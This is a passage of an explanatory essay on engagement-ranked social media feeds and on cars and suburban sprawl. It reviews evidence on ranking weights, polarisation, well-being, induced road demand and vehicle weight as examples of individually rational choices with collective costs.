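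A more basic counterexample seems to be the collective trap, in which each person gains by adopting something although all would be better off if nobody had it. In the commuter town, everyone now drives and everyone has lost ten minutes. Their choice to drive doesn't show that cars made them better off, because each of them compares the car with today's bus, not with the bus that ran before anyone had a car.

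I think Garfinkel's point survives this, but in a different form. <br>

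## Recommender systems built for engagement

Garfinkel's argument depends on users knowing what a technology does to them and leaving when it isn't worth it. Feeds are a hard case because platforms choose what to show people based on records of what they do, and people often do things they would not choose on reflection. Feeds are also the precedent with the best evidence, because a company, or a researcher with a browser extension, can randomly assign users to different feeds. Nobody can run the same kind of experiment on suburbs by moving a random half of a city's residents.

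### How a feed gets its order

When a user opens the app, the platform gathers candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers whose posts did well with similar users. For each post, a model estimates how likely she is to take each of several actions, such as liking it, replying to it or watching it for a certain time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking used ten such predictions in April 2023.

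The platform then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. If p₁ is the chance of the first action and w₁ is the value the platform places on it, the post's score is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

The platform sorts the posts by score, highest first. The full scoring formula often has hundreds of further terms or adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which describes a workshop where people from seven large platforms shared what they knew. Finally, the platform records what the user does with the posts and trains its models on those records.

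Suppose a feed ranks posts only by likes and comments, and a like is worth 1 point. The top post will be either a friend's holiday photo or a stranger's claim that the council plans to sell a park.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 2 | Score if a comment is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Park post | 8% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.33 |

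The photo ranks higher when a comment is worth less than 3 points, and the park post ranks higher when it is worth more. The model's predictions are the same in both columns and may be perfectly accurate. The columns differ only in the weight, which someone at the company chose. The formula also treats all comments alike, so a reply calling the stranger a liar raises his post's score as much as a reply thanking him.

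Retraining can magnify the effect of the weight. Once park posts appear at the top, more people see them and comment, and the platform collects more data on who responds to them. People who write posts for a living notice what does well and write more of it.

Companies mostly judge the weights by whether users keep coming back. Teams typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch and measure their longer-term goals over 6 to 12 months, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who also find no consensus on how to calculate the weights that best retain users in the long run. A predicted comment therefore serves as a proxy for a return visit, but a return visit is a doubtful measure of whether the user was glad to have used the product.

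### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly among friends and family. He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for us, but that passive reading may not be. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. By this explanation, Facebook was replacing a bad proxy for users' well-being with a better one. Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to the *Wall Street Journal* suggest another motive. Comments and other activity had fallen during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using the site.

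The *Journal* published the weights in 2021. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. At 30 points a comment, the park post in the example would score 1.58 and the holiday photo 0.50.

Facebook's own researchers soon reported side effects, including unusually high levels of misinformation, toxic posts and violent content among reshares. Political parties in Europe told the company that the new ranking rewarded attacks on opponents. One party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks, and leaked documents are only a partial record, so this is only moderately good evidence of what the 2018 change did.

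The evidence on emoji reactions is better, because Facebook's data scientists measured the effect of changing a reaction's weight in the ranking. From 2017, an angry face counted five times as much as a like. Facebook reduced this weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the *Washington Post*, users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

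Staff had also proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts it expected to spread through long chains of reshares. The company did this for political and health posts, but the *Journal* reported that Zuckerberg resisted a wider change if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions, the measure staff were questioning. In 2021, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook went further and stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares for political content.

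### What engagement ranking selects

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) write in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that recommendation algorithms optimised for engagement "produce polarization as a byproduct of success". There is strong evidence for one part of this claim, that ranking puts more hostile material in feeds, but much less evidence for the other part, that such feeds make people more hostile.

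Milli and colleagues tested the first claim on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the top ten tweets Twitter had chosen, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. Comparing the two lists separates the effect of Twitter's ranking from the effect of participants' own choice to follow angry people.

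The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 SD. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they slightly preferred the ranked ones overall (0.06 SD) but liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest political tweets (0.18 SD).

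The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and each audit captured only a single moment. Twitter's ranking had also influenced whom the participants followed, so it may have affected the newest tweets too. In that case, the measured gap would be smaller than the ranking's true effect.

A longer experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, found the same pattern. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. A feed that imitated commercial engagement ranking showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Users of the engagement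 feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they posted, liked and shared no differently from the other groups.

Newest-first feeds can also cause harm. When Meta gave some users such a feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Commercial rankings penalize low-quality posts as well as rewarding engagement, and switching to newest-first order removes the penalties too.

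### Does a different feed change people?

The best-known evidence that engagement-ranked feeds don't polarise users comes from an experiment during the 2020 US presidential election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, randomly assigned some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to newest-first feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the apps and saw quite different posts, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Critics later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the comparison group's feed was not entirely typical.

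Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suggest another reason for the null result. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either the ranked feed or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks. They assigned the feeds at random and recorded which one each person had used before, so they could study the effect of turning ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off.

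Switching people from X's newest-first feed to its ranked feed moved an index of their views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 SD, but switching people from the ranked feed to newest-first changed none of the political attitudes measured. Among people who started on newest-first, 25.2% of those moved to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on newest-first. The ranked feed showed conservative posts more often than the newest-first feed did, and posts from news organisations 58% less often.

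Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then followed. People who later switch ranking off still see posts from those accounts. If this is right, an experiment that turns ranking off for established users will miss effects that have already happened. It would also limit what a redesign could achieve, because better ranking weights would not undo the follows that the old ones encouraged. One reason for caution is that only about a quarter of participants had been using the newest-first feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

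Even this experiment found no effect on affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party rather than disagreement about policy. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Changing affective polarisation seems to require a treatment that specifically targets hostile posts.

For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension pushed such posts down for some users and added more of them for others. The treatment lasted a week, and 1,256 people completed the study. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group,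 with a plausible range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The treatment also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but no such change appeared in the survey afterwards.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested similar ideas for longer in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for six months around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another inserted news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

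Taken together, the five rankings reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. That gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades. The researchers' full index of polarisation fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. They found significant effects on three of the ten main outcomes they had chosen in advance, so the polarisation result would be fragile on its own. It is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size in a separate experiment, although both teams used much the same technique.

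None of these experiments can measure what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. When a researcher re-ranks one person's feed, politicians and influencers keep writing for the old ranking. The Polish party's account suggests that this matters, since the party changed its posts to suit what it believed the ranking rewarded. Some of the harm is interactive, in the sense used for the commuter town, and an experiment on scattered individuals holds that part constant. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects than theirs, which is plausible but untested.

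### Leaving the app altogether

Most experiments on well-being have had people stop using the app instead of changing how it ranks posts. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, their views on political issues became less polarised, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

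Before the experiment, the typical user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for those four weeks, which suggests that Facebook was worth about that much to her. Yet people who gave it up reported being slightly happier. Several weeks after the payments ended, the treated group still used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group. They seem to have learned something from the break that they had not learned from ordinary use, which casts doubt on the assumption that users already know how a product affects them.

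A follow-up, *Digital Addiction* (2022), tried to measure how much use people regret. Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave about 2,000 Android users combinations of cash for using their phones less and an app for setting their own limits. People given only the app used it and cut their time on the most tempting apps by about 16%. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to set such limits. The researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

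A much larger deactivation study took place around the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 SD, and doing the same with Instagram improved it by 0.04 SD. These average gains are small, but a few people could have had large ones.

Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this rollout to study what happened when a student's whole social circle joined. They compared student health surveys from before and after Facebook's arrival with surveys from colleges that did not yet have it. An index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect that other research attributes to losing a job. The evidence suggested that unfavourable comparison with other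 students was the main cause.

Facebook launched the News Feed in September 2006, after the last of these colleges had joined. Before then, students chose which profiles to visit, and no formula predicted their comments. If the estimate is right, a social network can harm its users' mental health without ranking content by engagement.

### The dispute over teenagers

Researchers disagree about whether social media explains a decline in teenagers' mental health. In US government surveys, the share of teenage girls reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt attributes much of this to smartphones and social media. He points out that the rise began just as teenagers acquired both, that it was steep among girls, who use visual social media more than boys do, and that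 similar trends appeared in several other countries. Heavy users are also more likely to be depressed than light users. He proposes that smartphones and social media do harm chiefly by reducing sleep and time with friends in person, and by fragmenting attention.

Haidt's best argument is that social media may be a collective trap for teenagers, since a girl who quits Instagram alone may lose touch with her friends. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that many students would pay to have everyone, themselves included, leave these apps, which fits this argument well. The argument also implies that experiments in which people leave one at a time understate the harm.

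Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has long studied adolescents' mental health, replied in a review for *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt describes and had found a mix of null, small and inconsistent associations. Any association may exist because unhappy teenagers go online more. She worries that blaming phones will draw money and attention away from causes better supported by evidence, such as poverty, violence and discrimination, and from treatment that many teenagers cannot get.

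Andrew Przybylski objects on statistical grounds. In 2019, he and Amy Orben analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, for instance by choosing different questions or control variables, and some choices produce alarming results while others produce reassuring ones. Orben and Przybylski ran a very large number of these analyses and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre later compared the spread of Facebook with well-being in 72 countries and found no sign of widespread psychological harm.

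Haidt and his collaborators answer that the 0.4% figure combines boys with girls and Instagram with television, and that the association is several times stronger for girls and social media alone. A small share of variation is also compatible with a serious risk. Suppose half of teenagers are heavy users, and 15% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 10% of light users. Heavy users then have a 50% higher risk, yet heavy use explains only about 0.6% of the variation in who is depressed. But Odgers's main point is about causation, and this example doesn't show that social media causes the difference.

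The critics seem to have the stronger case about individuals. A 2024 meta-analysis by Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect on well-being too small to distinguish from zero, although Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that the longer experiments did show benefits. Neither side has decisive evidence on the group effect. The college study supports Haidt, but it covers older students and a very different Facebook. The comparison of 72 countries is broad but could easily miss harm confined to young girls.

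Australia has begun something closer to a test of the group effect. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026 the government said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, but children can open new ones or move to apps the law doesn't cover. Researchers could compare children just below 16 with those just above, but the two groups are often friends, so a change in one will affect the other. Even a clear improvement would not show that ranking had caused the harm, because the law restricts accounts without changing how platforms rank content.

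### The proxy, the network and the business

If the harm of feeds comes from the proxy objective, which engineers could replace, then ranking by what people say they want should produce noticeably different feeds. Milli and colleagues tested this by re-sorting each person's roughly twenty tweets according to whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, most of this bias went away.

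In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. The order they chose was less similar to the engagement-ranked order than a random order was. Their feeds contained about as much content from the opposing political side as the engagement-ranked feed did, which suggests that the bias Milli and colleagues found is not inevitable.

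What people say they want depends on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed to the baseline by 48% to 29%, with the rest neutral. Those who filled in a structured form were almost evenly split between their feed and the baseline.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used answers to survey questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" in their rankings. Few users answer, so the platform has to predict what the others would say, and one company reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Stated preference is therefore a noisy target, and people's answers may reflect what they would like to read more than what they do read. Ranking posts by stated preference can still be better than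 ranking them by the number of angry comments they get.

Readers can also like a feed that misleads them. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports an experiment in which personalised engagement ranking left people with less accurate and more polarised beliefs than other rankings did. Feeds ranked this way can feel informative and satisfying, so a designer who aimed only at satisfaction would not have noticed the problem. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which about 1,000 people read feeds compiled from short argumentative posts and reported their beliefs before and after.

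The rival diagnosis is that the network itself causes the trouble. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simulated platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on an American survey respondent. The users could post, repost and follow one another, and they soon sorted themselves by party. About 92% of follows were between users on the same side. The top tenth of users collected 75–80% of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more influence. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation.

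Their basic model does not quite support this, because half of every simulated timeline consisted of widely reposted posts from strangers, a crude form of engagement ranking. The version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a fairer test. In that version, attention was spread much more evenly, and the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. Partisan sorting did not lessen, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger. The simulation therefore suggests that ranking accounts for much of the concentration of attention, but that echo chambers form without it.

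How far this applies to people is uncertain. A language model told to act as a Republican or a Democrat may play a stereotype who follows only its own side. Larooij and Törnberg found similar patterns with two other models, but those could share the same stereotypes. They describe validation as a persistent challenge and offer their findings as a starting point. Design choices can also change the results. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of a different echo-chamber simulation, in which the echo chambers weakened when the agents were given a simpler kind of memory. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for a standard that such work has yet to meet.

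Larooij and Törnberg also simulated a ranking that promoted empathetic and well-reasoned posts. The ranking weakened the advantage of extreme users and raised the share of follows across party lines from about 8% to 13%, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts. They take such modest results as a reason to rethink the basic design of platforms, though a platform's engineers might reasonably regard this one as progress.

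The advertising business may also be to blame, since a company that sells attention might refuse any design that reduces it. In the 2020 experiment, newest-first feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and Twitter users on a long-running newest-first feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Better-targeted changes reduce engagement far less. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly under the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. Northwestern University reports that, after the election, Bluesky users enjoyed a feed by Brady and colleagues that reduced the reach of extreme and very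 frequent posters more than they enjoyed the engagement-ranked feed.

Companies have been slow to adopt these improvements, perhaps partly because they judge the results too soon. Cunningham and colleagues collected two examples. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed some of its quality penalties for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases, a manager who relied on a two-week test would have made the wrong choice, even for the company's own profits.

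Profit alone would not motivate every change, though. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's estimate implies that a platform that helped its users overcome their self-control problems would lose nearly a third of the time they spend on it. Better rankings have also done little for mental health so far. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being from their changes taken together, and Gauthier and colleagues found none from turning X's ranking on or off, whereas people who left Facebook felt slightly better. The case for better design is therefore strongest for hostility and falsehood in the feed, and weakest for harm from the hours people spend there or from comparing themselves with their friends.

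## Cars, roads and suburban sprawl

Engineers have worked on car safety for far longer than anyone has worked on the safety of feeds, and they have largely succeeded in protecting the people inside the car. In 1965, when the industry still blamed most crashes on bad driving, the American lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He began with the Chevrolet Corvair, the model in which Erling Larsen crashed, and argued that the car's rear suspension could make drivers lose control. Government tests in 1972 found that the Corvair handled about as well as similar cars of its day. Nader's argument about the "second collision" has held up better. Just after a car hits something, the people in it hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen, and designers can make those less deadly even if drivers never improve.

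Kroll and colleagues emphasize that Nader saw car safety as a problem with interlocking responsibilities across society. In 1966, Congress dealt with drivers and roads in one law and with cars in another, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The second law defines motor vehicle safety as "the performance of motor vehicles or motor vehicle equipment" in a way that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents and injury, which is close to a legal definition of unit-level safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the law, could require seat belts and steering columns that collapse on impact, but it had no authority over how far people lived from work.

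### Safer miles, and more of them

In 1966, 5.50 people died in traffic for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). By 2024 the rate was 1.19. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.10 for 2025. The latest official figure is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (10 November 2026).

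The law was not the only reason the rate fell. The rate dropped by 77% in the 45 years before 1966 and by 80% in the 45 years after, so the law's effect is easy to miss in the long trend. But in the five years leading up to 1966, the rate had risen from 4.92 to 5.50.

The Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2017) cites an NHTSA estimate that improvements to vehicles reduced the risk of death by 56% between 1960 and 2012. Those improvements alone would have lowered the 1960 rate of 5.06 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles to about 2.2. The actual rate in 2012 was 1.14, so other changes, such as better roads, less drunk driving and faster emergency care, must have roughly halved it again.

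NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the agency's standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. The agency's own analysts did the underlying research, which includes a report on costs and benefits by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024). Nobody can count these lives directly because, as the journalist Christopher Jensen explains, police record who died in a crash but may not record that a passenger survived because of her seat belt. The estimate could be wrong by a wide margin without changing the conclusion that the standards saved a great many people.

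Total traffic deaths have fallen much less than deaths per mile driven, because Americans drove about 3.6 times as far in 2025 as in 1966.

| | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 5.50 | 926 | 50,894 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 3,324 | 36,640 |
| 2025 miles at the 1966 rate | 5.50 | 3,324 | about 183,000 |
| 1966 miles at the 2025 rate | 1.10 | 926 | about 10,200 |

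The death rate per mile in 2025 was a fifth of the 1966 rate, but people drove 3.6 times as many miles, so deaths fell by only 28% (0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72). The last two rows show how large these two opposing changes were. They are not forecasts of what would have happened, since people might have driven less if driving had stayed so dangerous.

Part of the extra driving came from population growth of a little over 70%. The rest came from each person driving more, about 9,800 miles a year instead of 4,700. Deaths per person therefore fell by nearly 60%, compared with 80% for deaths per mile. The rate per mile can make a society look safer than it is. If a shop closes and its customers have to drive twice as far to the next one, halving the death rate per mile leaves a trip to the shop as dangerous as before.

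### How cheap distance rearranged towns

Suppose everyone works in the centre of a town and is willing to spend half an hour getting there. A commuter who travels at speed v for time t can live anywhere within a circle of area π(vt)² around the centre. On foot, at 3 miles an hour, that circle covers about 7 square miles. A streetcar at 10 miles an hour expands it to about 79, provided the tracks go everywhere, and a car at 30 miles an hour expands it to about 707. Because the area grows with the square of the speed, a commuter who travels ten times as fast has a hundred times as much land to choose from.

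In the 1960s, the economists William Alonso, Edwin Mills and Richard Muth explained why cities spread out when travel gets faster. Land near the centre is expensive because it saves people travel time. Faster travel brings much more land within reach, so rents fall and people take bigger plots. People also have more money left after paying for their commute, and they spend some of it on more space. Both effects lower the city's density, although nobody has decided to spread it out.

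Low density makes public transport harder to sustain because fewer people live near each stop. About 0.8 square miles lie within half a mile of a bus stop. At 15,000 people per square mile, nearly 12,000 can walk to the stop, but at 2,500 per square mile, fewer than 2,000 can. The bus and its driver cost the same in both places, so service shrinks where density is low, as it did in the commuter town.

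Employers then had less reason to stay near the station. Lorries could reach a cheap site beside a highway, a single-storey factory was easier to run than a tall one, and the workers had cars. Shops that moved out needed parking, and car parks pushed buildings further apart. Households without a car now had trouble reaching work or food, and a council that wanted to bring back frequent buses had to serve streets, houses and offices laid out for driving. Dependence on cars had become physically entrenched, since much of the investment was in roads and buildings.

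### Testing whether highways emptied the cities

Between 1950 and 1990, the population of large American central cities fell by 17% within their 1950 boundaries, while their metropolitan areas grew by 72%. Simply comparing cities with many and few highways can't show whether roads caused this shift, because governments also build roads to places where people have already moved.

Baum-Snow (2007), in *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, used the national highway plan that the federal government approved in 1947 to exclude roads that a city got because its people were already leaving. The plan was meant to connect distant cities for trade and defence, and the 1944 law behind it did not mention local commuting. Some cities were due for several highways just because they lay near other large cities. Baum-Snow used the number of highways planned for each city to predict how many it would get,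 then compared population changes across cities with different predictions.

For the method to work, the planned highways must be unrelated to which cities would have spread out anyway. Baum-Snow checked this in several ways. Metropolitan areas that grew quickly during the 1940s ended up with more highways, but the plan had not assigned them more. The highways planned in the 1940s also did not predict which central cities lost people between 1910 and 1950, before the highways were built.

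He counted each highway running out from the city centre as a "ray", so a road that passed through the city counted as two. Each ray reduced the central city's population by about 9%, so a highway passing through reduced it by about 18%. In Austin, Texas, for example, nearly all the new housing between 1950 and 1990 went up along the city's single highway, which ran north to south.

Baum-Snow calculates that without the interstate system, central-city population would have grown by 8% instead of falling by 17%. He concludes that highways explain about a third of the change in city population relative to the whole metropolitan area. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 139 metropolitan areas. The estimates based on the plan are about twice as large as those from a plain comparison, though one would expect them to be smaller if governments had mainly built roads to follow people.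 Baum-Snow attributes most of the gap to highways that his count omitted, such as those between suburbs. He calculates that omitting them makes the plain estimate too small by up to about one percentage point per ray, and the plan-based estimate too large by up to about three.

Two-thirds of the change still needs another explanation. Brown University's (2006) announcement of the study listed earlier explanations, including rising crime, the desegregation of city schools and better telecommunications. Marginal Revolution's *How much did highways really matter for suburbanization?* (2009) quotes a critique by Wendell Cox, Peter Gordon and Christian Redfearn, who point out that American suburbs began to grow along streetcar lines in the late nineteenth century and were outgrowing central cities well before 1950. They put more weight on rising wealth and on what people wanted. This is good evidence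 against the claim that the interstates started suburbanisation, but weaker evidence against Baum-Snow, because a trend that affected all cities equally would cancel out when he compared cities with more and fewer highways.

Baum-Snow (2011), in *Urban Transport Expansions, Employment Decentralization, and the Spatial Scope of Agglomeration Economies*, used the same kind of evidence for 1960 to 2000 and found that highways dispersed workplaces too, but significantly less than homes. Many people who moved out therefore still drove back into the city for work on the same highways.

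### New roads fill up

In the 1950s most engineers and officials expected urban highways to relieve congestion. Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner tested this in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), using data on American metropolitan areas from 1983, 1993 and 2003. Like Baum-Snow, they faced the problem that cities with growing traffic build more roads. They therefore predicted each city's supply of interstates from the 1947 plan, 1898 railway lines and the routes of early explorers, all of which were set before anyone could know where traffic would be congested in 1993.

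Their main result was an elasticity of 1.03, which means that 1% more lane-kilometres of interstate led to about 1.03% more driving on interstates. If the elasticity is ε and a city multiplies its lanes by g, traffic grows by a factor of g^ε and traffic per lane changes by a factor of g^(ε − 1). When ε is 1, each lane is as crowded as before. If ε were 0.7, a city that added 10% to its lanes would have about 3% less traffic in each.

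The extra traffic came from residents who drove more, from lorries and from people who moved to the area. Little of it had shifted from other roads. Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that more public transport reduced total driving, presumably because new drivers fill the road space freed by people who switch to the bus.

Later studies mostly found similar results. Wen-Tai Hsu and Hongliang Zhang (2014) found elasticities of 1.24 to 1.34 on Japanese expressways, and Kent Hymel (2019) found values between about 0.9 and 1.1 in the United States. Miquel-Àngel Garcia-López and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in 545 European cities, but with much less induced traffic where drivers paid tolls. The main exception is an older study of particular projects, in which Robert Cervero (2003) followed 24 Californian freeway expansions over 15 years and estimated a long-run elasticity of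 only about 0.4. Widening a road may well ease congestion in its corridor for years, even if road building does not ease it across the metropolitan area.

Induced demand also limits what a carmaker could do about congestion. Halving the road space each car needs is much like doubling the number of lanes, so if the elasticity of driving with respect to road capacity is near 1, more driving would fill the space. The same applies to driverless cars that follow one another more closely. The extra trips benefit the people who make them, but traffic moves at the old speed, without the shorter journeys that officials usually promise when they ask for road funding.

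### When safety for one driver is danger for another

Weight is the clearest case of a unit-level safety feature that does harm in the aggregate. When two cars of masses m₁ and m₂ collide head-on and stick together, the first car's speed changes by

Δv₁ = V × m₂/(m₁ + m₂),

where V is the speed at which they approach each other. A larger sudden change in speed is more dangerous for the people inside. If two cars of 3,000 pounds meet at 30 miles an hour each, both change speed by 30. If one of them weighs 4,000 pounds, its own change drops to about 26 and the lighter car's rises to about 34. If the second driver then also buys a car of 4,000 pounds, both are back at 30.

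Using police records of American crashes, Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer found in *Pounds That Kill* (2014) that, for a vehicle of a given weight, colliding with one 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of a death inside it by 40–50%. They valued all the harm that drivers impose on others through crashes at the equivalent of a petrol tax of 97 cents a gallon. A buyer who chooses a heavier car for her family's safety is making a reasonable decision, but it gives her neighbours a reason to do the same. Even if everyone buys a bigger car, the occupants gain some protection, because a bigger car can have more room to crumple and does better against a tree, but pedestrians are in more danger.

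NHTSA bases its frontal-crash star ratings on a test that runs a car into a fixed barrier. This resembles a collision with an identical car, so the agency warns shoppers to compare these ratings only between vehicles of similar weight. A heavy pickup and a small hatchback can both have five stars, although the pickup's occupants would fare much better if the two collided. For decades the ratings have covered danger to a vehicle's occupants, with no penalty for danger to anyone outside. A manufacturer can therefore make a vehicle heavier, and more dangerous to other people on the road, without losing stars.

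American pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. *Car harm* (Miner, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which children hit by an SUV were eight times as likely to die as children hit by an ordinary car. SUVs made up 46% of car sales worldwide by the time of that review. Vehicle weight is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because total road deaths had fallen for 16 quarters in a row by early 2026, according to NHTSA, even though Americans had not gone back to small cars. Cyclist deaths, however, rose 4% to 1,148 in 2025, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*.

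The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to the new safety standards by taking more risks, which offset the lives saved and moved some deaths from occupants to pedestrians. Later research has not supported a full offset. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that seat-belt laws reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that people who wore belts drove more dangerously.

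Better products can still help here. Crash ratings could also cover pedestrians, using a dummy, and the occupants of the other vehicle, which would give manufacturers who want high ratings a reason to build lower and lighter fronts. Automatic emergency braking protects people in front of the car. NHTSA has required it on future models and estimated that it would prevent 362 deaths a year, but Potter reports that in November 2026 the agency gave carmakers two more years to comply.

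### What the global death toll counts

Miner and colleagues estimate that cars and the system built around them have killed 60 to 80 million people since their invention, about as many as died in the two World Wars, and injured at least 2 billion. They attribute about 1.67 million deaths a year to this system, or one death in every 34. Crashes cause roughly 1.3 million of these, and air pollution from traffic and some forms of lead exposure cause the rest.

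Despite the paper's title, the toll covers crashes of all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, buses and lorries. A society that gave up private cars would still want most of its lorries, so the toll overstates the harm from private cars alone. It is too low in other respects because it leaves out deaths from traffic noise and from sitting in a car instead of walking, and Miner and colleagues call it conservative for that reason.

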